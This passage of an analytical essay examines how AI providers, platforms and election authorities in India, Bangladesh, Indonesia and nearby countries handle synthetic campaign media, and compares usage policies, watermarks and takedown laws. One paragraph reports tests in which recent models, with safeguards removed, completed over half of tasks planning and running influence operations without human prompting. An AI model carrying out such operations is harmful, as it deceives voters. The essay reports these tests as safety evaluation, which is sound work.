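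Rizal also reached OpenAI's models through Microsoft, whose cloud service, Azure, hosted Pemilu.AI. He said he had worked closely with Microsoft to comply with regulations. Microsoft would not discuss a customer. If OpenAI could see little of what happened on Azure, that might explain why its review found nothing. Anthropic's *U.S. elections readiness* (2024) suggests that other providers also worried about missing misuse on other companies' clouds, since Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, was working with Amazon and Google to detect misuse of its models on theirs.

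Even a quick ban might not have stopped Rizal for long, because Google's sales team had approached him and he was already trying a version of Pemilu.AI on Google's AI. Google confirmed the preliminary work and told Reuters that it banned misinformation but did not otherwise restrict campaigning with its Bard chatbot.

Glenn Ellingson, who used to work on such problems at Meta, told Biddle that it is very expensive for a global company to understand every country's politics from the inside. It will probably catch the biggest abuses but miss others in places its staff know less well. This could explain why a provider would overlook a speech in Indonesian for a provincial candidate, but not the cartoon, which appeared on billboards across the country and which Midjourney could have recognised without understanding Indonesian.

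The companies also chose which elections to protect first. ElevenLabs, the voice-cloning company, started its list of blocked voices with candidates in the United States and the United Kingdom. In the week before Indonesians voted, Midjourney was considering whether to block pictures of Joe Biden and Donald Trump, according to news reports collected in the OECD's *AI-Generated Political Deepfakes Prompt Midjourney to Consider Ban Ahead of US Election*.

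The lack of any penalty was probably the most important weakness, because the cartoon was a clear and well-known violation. Midjourney threatens to ban users who break its terms, but a ban would punish the artist who holds the account. The party would keep the pictures and could hire someone else.

### Tests of the image generators

In early 2024 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested whether popular image generators would produce election disinformation. Nover reports in *Midjourney quiets down politics* that the generators did so in 41 per cent of attempts. Midjourney did so most often, at 65 per cent. The Center tested each of the four generators the same number of times, so the other three averaged about 33 per cent.

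Midjourney began blocking images of Biden and Trump a few weeks later. Its chief executive, David Holz, told users that he didn't care much about political speech and didn't want to spend all his time policing it. AP's *AI image generator Midjourney blocks images of Biden and Trump* reports that he described the block as temporary and admitted that "this moderation stuff is kind of hard". AP's journalists tested the block and got a warning. *Fake Image Factories II* (2024), the Center's follow-up, found that Midjourney still produced misleading images of American and European politicians.

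These rates depend on what the testers asked for, so they do not measure how often ordinary users succeed. They also have little to do with what happened in Indonesia. The Center requested images that could pass as evidence of something false, and a generator that refused every request could still draw a chubby-cheeked Prabowo holding his cat. Blocking two American names would not have prevented images of him either.

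### The rules in late 2026

Midjourney has kept its ban on use for political campaigns. Its *Terms of Service* (2026), in force since 27 May, repeat the 2024 wording, and its *Community Guidelines* add that users should not assume a request is allowed just because the software accepts it.

OpenAI also still bans campaigning, but now explains in detail what the ban covers. Its *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines campaigning as producing or distributing "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. Campaign staff may use OpenAI's tools to summarise polls, write internal memos or draft a speech that a person will deliver. They may not use the tools for robocalls, public chatbots, fake testimonials or messages tailored to groups of voters, even if a human checks each message. These rules might allow Pemilu.AI's speeches but would prohibit its posts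 for particular constituencies.

OpenAI does not say how many messages count as "scaled". The Prabowo cartoon would be hard to classify, since an artist can make it with one request and a campaign can then print it thousands of times. The definition includes distribution, so the billboards would probably break the rule even if the drawing alone did not.

Anthropic, by contrast, has loosened its rules. In 2024 it prohibited using Claude to promote any candidate, party or issue. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) replaced this with narrower limits on deception and voter targeting, after users complained that the blanket ban obstructed policy research, civic education and political writing. By April 2026 the company was testing whether Claude fulfilled legitimate requests, including those for campaign content, and refused harmful ones. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards*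 (2026) reports that the company's two newest models at the time responded appropriately to 100 and 99.8 per cent of 600 requests, half of them legitimate and half harmful.

Anthropic has since revised its *Usage Policy* again. The new version prohibits mass automated calls to voters that hide their artificial origin, and undisclosed synthetic media that falsely appear to come from a real candidate. Its section on democratic processes no longer lists voter targeting. Its effective date is 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*.

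Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) prohibits impersonating a person, "living or dead", without explicit disclosure and in order to deceive, but it does not ban campaigning.

ElevenLabs' *An update on our preparation for elections* (2024) prohibited all campaigning and the mimicking of candidates and elected officials. Its *Strengthening and protecting elections* (2026) describes technical safeguards and does not mention a campaign ban. The company's *Prohibited Use Policy* (2026) also binds people who use its technology through a reseller or another company's app, which at least on paper closes the route Rizal used to reach OpenAI's models.

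| Provider | Campaigning | Portraying real people | Marking and disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No messaging at scale or public chatbots; drafting and internal work allowed | No impersonation or deceptive synthetic media | Hidden watermark and signed metadata on images |
| Google | No ban | No deceptive impersonation without disclosure, living or dead | Users may not pass off output as purely human work in order to deceive |
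| Anthropic | Allowed unless deceptive or disruptive | No content that falsely appears to come from a real candidate | Calls at scale may not hide that they are artificial |
| Midjourney | Banned | No images of real people that could harass, defame or otherwise harm | Users may not mislead recipients about an image's nature or source |
| ElevenLabs | Banned in 2024; no ban mentioned in the 2026 statement | Blocks clones of many public figures and checks that the user is the speaker | Hidden watermark; company can trace audio to an account |

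Most of these rules depend on whether a portrayal deceives or harms somebody, not on whether the person portrayed agreed to it. ElevenLabs checks consent more directly. A user who uploads a voice sample must also read out a newly generated script, and software compares the two voices.

Shakti Singh Rathore, the BJP volunteer whose voice Jadoun cloned for 300,000 calls, could easily pass that check, even though most of the recipients have never met him. The makers of a Suharto clone could not. Imran Khan's party, which used ElevenLabs' software for his speech from prison, would also fail, so the check might block a jailed leader who wants to be heard. The company's separate list of blocked voices, which is meant to cover political candidates, could stop him too.

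### Four approaches and the uses they would have stopped

The table below shows how four approaches apply to the best-documented uses, assuming that the maker used a provider's own service and that the provider enforced its rules. Midjourney and OpenAI did not enforce theirs in Indonesia.

| Use | Ban on campaigning | Ban on impersonation without consent | Embedded provenance marks | Account monitoring |
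|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suharto's speech for Golkar | Stops it | Stops it, unless heirs may consent | Little effect | Might catch it |
| Prabowo's cartoon | Stops it | No effect | Little effect | Would catch it |
| Cloned-voice calls | Stops them | Stops only those the speaker did not approve | Little effect on a phone call | Would catch large batches |
| Bangladesh's invented voters | Stops them | No effect | Helps fact-checkers afterwards | Would catch some |

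*A ban on campaigning* covers all four because it doesn't depend on whether anyone was deceived. OpenAI argues that its ban gives the public and governments more time to adapt to AI. Under a ban, the provider also doesn't have to judge whether a political claim is true, which a company in San Francisco is badly placed to do for a district in Rajasthan.

But a ban this broad would also stop useful applications, such as a chatbot that explains a candidate's programme or a dubbed speech that lets a Telugu speaker follow the prime minister. Supporters of AI in the Indonesian campaign told Reuters that it gave legislative candidates customised tools that only major contenders could otherwise afford. An unenforced ban may be worse than none, since a party that obeys it gives up tools its rivals still use. And now that Google and Anthropic both allow campaign content, a ban by OpenAI alone probably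 doesn't give governments much extra time.

*A ban on impersonation without consent* targets deception much better. It would cover Aamir Khan's supposed attack on Modi, Rahul Gandhi's "resignation" and the false boycott calls in Pakistan, without affecting Rathore or Prabowo. Whether it covers the dead depends on how a provider writes it. If only the person shown can consent, nobody may generate a video of Suharto giving a speech. Google's version depends instead on disclosure and deception, so the Golkar candidate who posted the Suharto video could argue that he complied because he disclosed in his post that it was made with AI.

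Neither version covers the invented fruit seller who criticised the Bangladesh Nationalist Party, because he resembles nobody in particular. Two of the five providers have a separate rule that clearly covers him. OpenAI prohibits fake testimonials and other astroturfing, and Anthropic prohibits fake personas that mislead people about how widely a view is held. Google, whose Veo 3 produced many of the invented voters, has only general clauses on misleading claims about democratic processes and on passing AI output off as human work.

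*Provenance marks* can help show where a file came from, but they do not stop anyone from making or posting a fake. The two main forms are signed metadata and watermarks. Signed metadata, under a standard called C2PA, travels with a file and can record its origin, but is easily lost in a screenshot. A watermark such as Google's SynthID is a pattern hidden in the image or sound itself. It carries less information but can survive screenshots and some other changes. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes adding SynthID to its images alongside the metadata it already used, and ElevenLabs has begun adding SynthID to its audio.

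A mark would mostly have confirmed what viewers of the Suharto video or the cartoon already knew, but it matters far more for invented voters, as Dismislab's SynthID checks showed. Most viewers will never run such a check, so they benefit only if a platform reads the mark and displays a label. Checking is also still fragmented. OpenAI's public tool identifies images made with its own products, and ElevenLabs' classifier identifies audio made with ElevenLabs. A fact-checker who gets a negative result from both learns only that the file probably did not come from either company.

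*Account monitoring* works best when one account generates a large amount of content. Someone who makes hundreds of thousands of recordings using the same script with different names is easy to spot, whatever the language. Activists in Bangladesh who each made a few eight-second clips would be much harder to spot, because a film student might also request a clip of a fruit seller with a grievance. If nobody directed the pro-Jamaat campaign centrally, as its supporters said, a provider could not have seen the size of the campaign from any single account.

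OpenAI monitors its tools for covert operations and has reported closing accounts that produced comments about Indian and Philippine politics. In May 2024, as voting in India was ending, the company announced that it had closed accounts run by Stoic, an Israeli political marketing firm. Stoic had begun generating comments that criticised the BJP and praised the Congress party. OpenAI said it had disrupted this activity within 24 hours of its start, and that none of the five operations in the report had meaningfully increased its audience by using the company's tools. In June 2025 it reported closing accounts linked to a marketing firm in the Philippines that had produced comments supporting President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. on TikTok and Facebook.

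These reports are reassuring about the operations OpenAI caught, but they can't show how many it missed. They also concern people who hid their identities, whereas the Indonesian campaigns hid very little. A national party preparing its publicity may seem like any other business customer to a provider. In its 2026 election statement, OpenAI promises to restrict or close abusive accounts, but it doesn't say how many campaigns it has cut off. Publishing that number by country would be an easy way to show whether it enforces the ban outside the United States.

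Anthropic's tests suggest that monitoring will become more important. In simulated conversations that imitated influence operations, its models responded appropriately 90 and 94 per cent of the time, noticeably less often than in the simpler test of 600 requests. The company also tested whether models could plan and run such an operation without human prompting. The latest models refused nearly every task with their safeguards on, but Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 completed more than half without them. Anthropic said the models would still need substantial human direction in practice.

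### Models that anyone can download

These approaches give a provider little control once it has published a model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training. Anyone with a suitable computer can then run the model without an account, so the provider cannot refuse requests or notice how many there are, and a competent user can switch off the watermark. Stable Diffusion was already available in this form in 2024, so Prabowo's artists could have drawn much the same cartoon without Midjourney. Jadoun's company trained its own model on Rathore's recordings, which suggests that a provider may have had no account to close in that case.

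After OpenAI cut off the Dean Phillips chatbot, the political committee behind it planned to try again with an open-source model, according to The Verge's *OpenAI banned a political chatbot developer in its first election misinformation action*.

Companies that host AI tools still have some power over people who want the best or easiest one. Party supporters in Bangladesh adopted Veo 3 quickly, presumably because they had nothing as good to run on their own computers. If Google had refused their requests, many of them would probably have gone back to photocards for a while. Small obstacles, such as the monthly charge that ElevenLabs introduced, may also deter people.

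A provider's refusal to make fakes is most effective while its model is clearly better than any that people can download. A six-month delay could keep a new kind of fake out of one election, but a party with a technician and a budget would have it for the next.

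## Tests of the rules: platforms and election law

How far a fake spreads depends mostly on platforms, election commissions and the police, not on the company whose model produced it. Meta, Google, TikTok, X and 16 other companies signed the Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections on 16 February 2024, after Bangladesh, Pakistan and Indonesia had voted.

### What the platforms promised

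The companies promised to develop ways to detect and label deceptive AI content and to respond to it quickly. The accord is voluntary and has no penalties. It covers convincing fakes of candidates, election officials and other important figures, and false information about how to vote. It does not cover invented people, such as a fictional fruit seller complaining about a party.

Each platform also had its own rules by the time India voted:

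| Platform | Ordinary posts | Political advertisements |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Labels AI content that users disclose or that carries a recognised mark | Advertisers must disclose realistic synthetic content |
| Google (YouTube) | Creators must disclose realistic synthetic scenes | Election advertisers must disclose realistic synthetic content |
| TikTok | Users must label realistic AI content; fake endorsements by public figures banned | Banned |
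| X | May label or remove deceptive media likely to cause harm | Allowed in some countries |

Meta requires advertisers to disclose realistic images or audio of real people doing or saying things they did not, and of any "realistic-looking person that does not exist", according to its reply printed in Ekō's *Meta approves series of violent, inflammatory, Islamophobic AI-generated ads targeting voters* (2024). The second category fits the invented voters in the Bangladeshi videos that Dismislab traced, but the rule applies only to paid advertisements, and those videos were posts on Facebook pages.

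The platforms rely heavily on uploaders to be honest about using AI in ordinary posts, and most of the AI videos that Islam and Abrar collected in Bangladesh in January 2026 carried no label. TikTok had meanwhile opened an "Election Information Center" with Bangladesh's Election Commission, according to Global Voices' *The social media battlefield*. Official information helps voters find polling stations but does little to counter false videos in their feeds.

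### Fourteen advertisements out of 22

Ekō, a corporate accountability group, tested Meta's checks on advertisements in May 2024 with India Civil Watch International. The researchers opened new Facebook accounts outside India and submitted 22 advertisements in English, Hindi, Bengali, Gujarati and Kannada. They based the texts on hate speech and false claims already common in India, and illustrated each with an image generated with Stable Diffusion, Midjourney or DALL-E. One advertisement said that Muslims must be burned. Another called for the execution of a prominent politician for supposed loyalty to Pakistan. Two claimed that people were destroying voting machines and urged a violent uprising.

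Between 8 and 13 May Meta approved 14 of the 22 advertisements, each within 24 hours. It rejected five for hate speech or incitement, and the other three only because they might be political and the accounts had not gone through the identity check that Meta requires for political advertising. None of the advertisements received an AI label. The researchers could also get a variant of an advertisement about burning Muslim places of worship approved in less than 12 hours by changing a few words or the picture. They withdrew all the advertisements before publication, so no Facebook user saw them.

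Meta told Storyboard18 (*Meta approved political ads inciting violence in India*) that it reviews ads both before and after they go live, and that it could not comment on ones the researchers had deleted. A later review might have caught some of them. But an ad about voting machines from an account without permission to run political ads should have failed the first review, whatever its picture showed.

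The test is weaker evidence about AI. Ekō submitted no matching advertisements with ordinary photographs, so the test cannot show whether synthetic images helped any of the 14 advertisements get approved, and the texts alone broke Meta's rules. Schneier on Security similarly argued that the harm from violent rhetoric in the wider campaign came more from the message than from the tool. The campaigners also wrote the 22 advertisements themselves, so the 64 per cent approval rate does not measure how much hateful advertising Meta approves in general.

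Part of Ekō's complaint about timing is doubtful too. India bans campaigning in the 48 hours before a constituency votes, and Ekō aimed the advertisements at places entering this "silence period". But Assam and Karnataka, two of the states it lists, finished voting on 7 May, the day before the first approval.

YouTube did worse in a similar test that did not depend on AI. Before the election, Global Witness and Access Now submitted 48 ads with false claims about fraud and voting procedures, in English, Hindi and Telugu. YouTube approved all 48, according to Global Witness' *YouTube approves disinformation ads in India ahead of general election*. Google replied that none had run and that the groups had deleted them before its remaining reviews. Global Witness says YouTube had rejected prohibited content in a comparable test before the 2022 US midterms, which suggests the company could have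 done better in India.

### WhatsApp and tiplines

Platform checks of this kind barely work inside a WhatsApp group. The app encrypts each message on the sender's phone and decrypts it on the recipient's, so the company cannot scan a file for a watermark, compare it with known fakes or attach a fact-checker's warning. If Facebook removes a false clip, the copies people have already saved and forwarded remain. A label that Facebook displays beside a video is also lost when somebody downloads and forwards the video, unless the maker put the label in the picture itself.

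WhatsApp can see some information, such as how many messages an account sends. It can close accounts that send in bulk, and it lets users forward a much-forwarded message to only one chat at a time. This limit slows harmless messages as much as false ones. In principle, the app could also check messages for watermarks on the recipient's phone after decrypting them, and show the result only to the recipient. The company would learn nothing about the message, but defenders of encryption could reasonably ask what else governments would then want the phone to check for.

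A tipline avoids the problem because the recipient chooses to share the message. A recipient who doubts a clip forwards it to a fact-checking organisation's number. Staff compare it with earlier fact-checks or investigate it, then send back an answer that the recipient can post in the group where the clip appeared. The correction then comes from a group member rather than a stranger, and the fact-checkers learn about material they could not otherwise see.

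Tiplines miss the fakes that nobody doubts, and they can be too slow on the eve of a vote. An election commission could help them check at least false claims that a candidate has withdrawn more quickly by giving them a direct contact for every candidate.

### India's rules

India's Election Commission first tried to restrain the parties. It published *ECI directs responsible and ethical use of social media platforms* (2024) on 6 May, more than two weeks after voting had begun. The Commission told parties not to publish deepfakes or any information that was "patently false, untrue or misleading", to remove such content within three hours of learning about it, and to warn the member responsible. The direction therefore covered cheapfakes, such as the edited video of Amit Shah, as well as voice clones.

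The Commission relied on laws that already applied to parties. Vision IAS (2024) lists section 123(4) of the Representation of the People Act 1951 among these laws. The section makes a false statement about a candidate's character or conduct a "corrupt practice". It also covers false statements about a candidate's withdrawal, the kind of lie told about Beauty Begum in Bangladesh. However, it applies only to candidates, their agents and people acting with their consent, and the usual remedy is a court challenge after the result.

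In January 2025 the Commission asked parties to label AI content, and on 24 October, shortly before Bihar voted, it specified how. A label had to fill at least 10 per cent of the visible area, or the first 10 per cent of an audio recording, according to Deccan Herald's *EC issues advisory to political parties on using AI-generated content*. For a 30-second cloned-voice call, that is three seconds, just long enough to say that the voice is computer-generated. The caption or metadata had to name whoever made the content. Without a person's consent, parties could not misrepresent their voice or appearance in a way likely to mislead voters. Parties also had to keep records of their AI material, according to Business Today's *ECI mandates clear labelling of AI-generated content in political campaigns* (2025).

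These advisories bind parties and their campaigners. To bind platforms, the central government amended its IT Rules on 10 February 2026, effective 20 February. The amended rules cover computer-generated or computer-altered audio and visual content that appears real and that viewers would probably take for a real person or event, according to Vikaspedia's *The Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules*. The person shown does not have to exist, so the definition includes invented voters. It excludes AI-written text and obvious cartoons such as Prabowo's. The rules also exempt good-faith technical and educational edits, according to Outlook Money's *AI-assisted content for educational purpose, clarity exempt from synthetic labelling* (2026).

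Before publishing an upload, a large platform must ask the user whether it is synthetic, use technical tools to check the answer, and label it prominently if it is. DW reports that the label must not be removable. The check should work well on a Veo 3 clip that still has its watermark. If a file comes from a downloaded model and has no watermark, the platform has to rely on either the user's answer or a detector that may be wrong.

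The rules also set deadlines for dealing with unlawful content and complaints:

| What starts the clock | Deadline |
|---|---|
| A court order, or a reasoned notice from an authorised official | 3 hours |
| A complaint about nudity, impersonation or morphed images | 2 hours |
| Certain other requests for removal | 36 hours |
| Other complaints | 7 days |

The three-hour deadline was previously 36 hours and the two-hour deadline 24, according to IANS's *Govt strengthens framework to curb AI‑generated deepfakes; mandates faster takedown* (2026). The three-hour limit applies to all unlawful content, AI-generated or not. A politician whose voice has been cloned can complain of impersonation, which starts the two-hour deadline. If an invented voter slanders a party, there is no impersonated person to make that complaint, so the party's fastest route is through a court or an official.

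The Election Commission used the three-hour limit against platforms during the state elections of spring 2026, as its press note *General Elections and bye-elections 2026* (2026) records. Between 15 March and 19 April the authorities acted on more than 11,000 posts and links, according to SCC Online (2026), or over 300 a day. That total does not measure how much synthetic media they stopped, because it combines removals and police cases with clarifications and rebuttals, and includes posts that broke other campaign rules.

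India still has no separate AI law. In August 2026 a parliamentary committee supported stricter rules and called for licensing of AI content creators to be examined, according to The Week's *Parliamentary panel backs stricter laws against deepfakes and AI misinformation* (2026). Licensing would be easy to impose on a company like Jadoun's, which works under its own name and records its clients' consent, but almost impossible to impose on an anonymous Facebook page. Hindustan Times' *BJP MP to propose bills seeking age checks for children* (2026) reported that a BJP member of parliament also planned a bill to penalise the misuse of deepfakes.

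On 8 October the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within a month (IANS, *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month*, 2026). Two weeks later he said that the risks of AI had crossed a threshold that called for a law (Hindustan Times, *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law*, 2026). By 6 December the paper was late, and the ministry gave developments in advanced AI models as the reason (Hindustan Times, *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed*, 2026). Parliament next sits for ten days from 21 December, so a new law before the first state elections of 2027 seems very unlikely.

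### A chief minister's dance

In September 2026, during an electricity shortage in Kerala, an Instagram account called AI Kavala posted a video of the state's chief minister, V. D. Satheesan, leading electricity board employees in an energetic dance that never took place. The account included an AI disclaimer in the original post and described the video as entertainment. The video passed five million views within hours, and later reports put the count above 10 million, according to Open Magazine's *Keralam chief minister VD Satheesan Never Danced*. Satheesan joked that he danced better than the film star Mohanlal, then asked how the law should treat such creations.

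The video looks realistic enough to fall under the labelling duty, but a label doesn't spoil the joke, which never depended on anyone believing that Satheesan had danced. A complaint from him about the use of his face would have been harder to handle, because Instagram would have had two hours to decide whether the clip was impersonation or satire, and the exemptions for technical and educational edits would not have helped.

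Removal would have been safer for the company. Under the amended rules, a platform that takes content down to comply keeps its protection from liability for users' posts, but it risks losing that protection if it leaves unlawful content up. A lawyer might well persuade a court that the dance was lawful, but doing so would take longer than two hours.

In practice, a lot depends on whether the politician finds the video funny. In May 2024, Modi shared the meme of himself dancing. That same month, police in Kolkata demanded the identity of an X user who had posted a similar video of Mamata Banerjee, West Bengal's chief minister.

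Realism alone is therefore a poor test for removal. A better test would be whether a clip makes a false claim that voters might act on. A realistic video of Satheesan dancing would change few votes, even if people believed it. A realistic video of him announcing a false polling date could keep people from voting, even if its maker called it satire.

### Bangladesh's ban

Bangladesh had a stricter rule on paper for its February 2026 election. Prothom Alo reports that the Representation of the People Order prohibited using AI to mislead voters with false, biased, hateful, obscene or defamatory content. The ban covered making, publishing and sharing such content, and applied to parties, candidates and anyone acting for them. Candidates also had to give the Election Commission details of their official social media accounts.

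On 12 December 2025 the chief election commissioner promised action against false AI content. But the synthetic soldier was still on Facebook four days after the army's warning in January, and Prothom Alo found no report of action against anyone. The interim government's press office referred the newspaper to the technology ministry, where an official said the ministry had opened four email addresses and a hotline and was processing complaints. Jamaat benefited from many of the invented voters, but its head of publicity also complained that the Commission had done too little about AI attacks on the party.

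The rule covers only people acting for a party, which may explain why nobody faced punishment. Uttorbongo Television's operators denied any political ties, and an investigator would have had to prove otherwise. That limit does not explain why the soldier video stayed online. The army had publicly disowned such videos, so officials hardly needed a forensic test before asking Facebook to remove this one.

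An older kind of rule, which limits when campaigning can start, might have been easier to apply. Official campaigning began on 22 January, and nobody could ask for votes for an electoral symbol before then. Videos containing such appeals were circulating weeks earlier, and a regulator could establish that without deciding whether they were synthetic or misleading. Abdul Alim, a former member of the country's election reform commission, told Prothom Alo that the law was unclear about online campaigning before symbols were allocated. He said the Election Commission could act, but he saw no sign that it was doing so.

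### Four other countries

Elsewhere in the region, governments have mostly adapted general laws or written narrow election rules:

| Country | Rule | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | Constitutional Court decision 166/PUU-XXI/2023, January 2025 | Candidates' campaign pictures must be original and not excessively manipulated with AI |
| Pakistan | Prevention of Electronic Crimes (Amendment) Act 2025 | Spreading information one knows or should know is false and likely to cause fear, panic or unrest; up to three years in prison |
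| Philippines | Election commission Resolution 11064, for the 2025 elections | Campaigns must disclose AI use and may not use deepfakes, cheapfakes or soft fakes to misinform |
| Singapore | Elections (Integrity of Online Advertising) (Amendment) Act 2024 | Realistic digital fakes of candidates in online election advertising, from the calling of the election until polls close |

Whether Indonesia's rule would have prohibited Prabowo's cartoon depends on how "excessively" is interpreted. The decision seems to apply more clearly to a poster that makes a 72-year-old look 50 than to a drawing that is obviously not a photograph.

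Singapore's law is the most precise. It covers flattering fakes as well as hostile ones, and ordinary editing as well as AI, if some people would reasonably believe the candidate had said or done what is shown. Such a law would cover the unlabelled clips of Indonesian candidates speaking Arabic, but not the cartoon. It might also cover dubbed speeches, even if the politician approved them, because he never spoke the translated words. It would not cover invented voters, because they are not candidates.

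Pakistan's law doesn't mention elections, and it applies whether or not AI was used. It could cover a fake call to boycott an election, but also a journalist's mistaken report if the authorities consider it likely to cause unrest.

### The risk to critics

Police can punish people for AI jokes under laws that aren't specific to AI. In May 2025 Indonesia's national police arrested an art student at the Bandung Institute of Technology for making an AI picture of Prabowo, by then president, kissing his predecessor Joko Widodo. Usman Hamid of Amnesty International called this the criminalisation of free speech, according to OECD's *Student Arrested for AI-Generated Prabowo-Jokowi Meme Prompts Amnesty Outcry* (2025). The Constitutional Court had recently ruled that an uproar on social media was not a crime, but the police relied on provisions about indecency and electronic information. They suspended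 her detention within days.

The picture almost certainly deceived nobody about the two men. Prabowo had won the presidency fifteen months earlier after a campaign built partly on AI pictures of himself, and no artist seems to have been arrested for making those. The law therefore protects politicians' dignity rather than voters, since it lets a candidate commission flattering pictures while the police detain a student over a mocking one.

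Indian police have also acted against AI content for reasons beyond deception. In March 2026, during Kerala's election campaign, they opened a case over an AI video on X that depicted the prime minister and the Election Commission. They said it could mislead the public and undermine the credibility of constitutional institutions, according to Onmanorama's *Kerala Police register case over AI-generated video targeting PM, ECI* (2026). The alert had come partly from the Commission's own staff. Police have good reason to stop a fake announcement about voting, but honest criticism can also lower an institution's credibility, and an election commission is badly placed to judge videos about itself.

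Governments reply that they are protecting people who cannot tell what is real. Vaishnaw said "people believe them" when speaking about deepfakes, and that they are lured into doing wrong things. Jitin Prasada, a junior IT minister, told parliament that labels and traceable metadata let users identify synthetic material. Under the rules, lawful AI content can stay up once it is labelled. A politician's complaint does not start the three-hour deadline, which requires a court order or a reasoned notice from an authorised official.

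There is a strong case for removing unlawful content quickly just before a vote. The old 36-hour limit would have been too slow to help Beauty Begum. But India's three-hour limit applies all year and to every kind of unlawful content. DW notes that the authorities can order removals under any Indian law, including laws on national security and public order. The urgency of polling day doesn't justify the same deadline for political jokes made outside an election period.

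A government could keep most of the benefit by applying the shortest deadline only in the last few days of a campaign, and only to false claims about who is standing or how, when or where to vote. Publishing each order and allowing a quick appeal would let outsiders see whether officials were using the deadline to remove false claims or to silence critics.

### Aiming at AI or at deception

A labelling rule has a major advantage for free speech, because platforms can apply it based on how a clip was made, without judging whether its message is true. A platform can label the clip of the synthetic fruit seller, for example, without deciding whether the Bangladesh Nationalist Party is corrupt. A rule about AI suits clips like this one, which persuade only if viewers believe a real person is speaking.

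It misses much of the deception in these elections, however. India's definition is wider than often assumed. It covers realistic alterations made with any computer program, so it probably includes the edited video of Amit Shah. But it doesn't cover genuine old videos with false captions, because nobody has altered the videos, or plain text falsely announcing that a candidate has withdrawn, and both were common in these elections.

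A rule against deceiving voters by any means would cover all of these, but someone would have to decide what is false, and Pakistan's law shows how much power that can give the authorities. The danger is smaller if the rule covers only facts that a court can check within an hour, such as whether a candidate is still standing or whether the polling date has changed. India's 1951 Act already covers false claims that a candidate has withdrawn. Parliament could extend that provision to anyone who knowingly publishes such a claim, and have a judge on duty the night before the vote.
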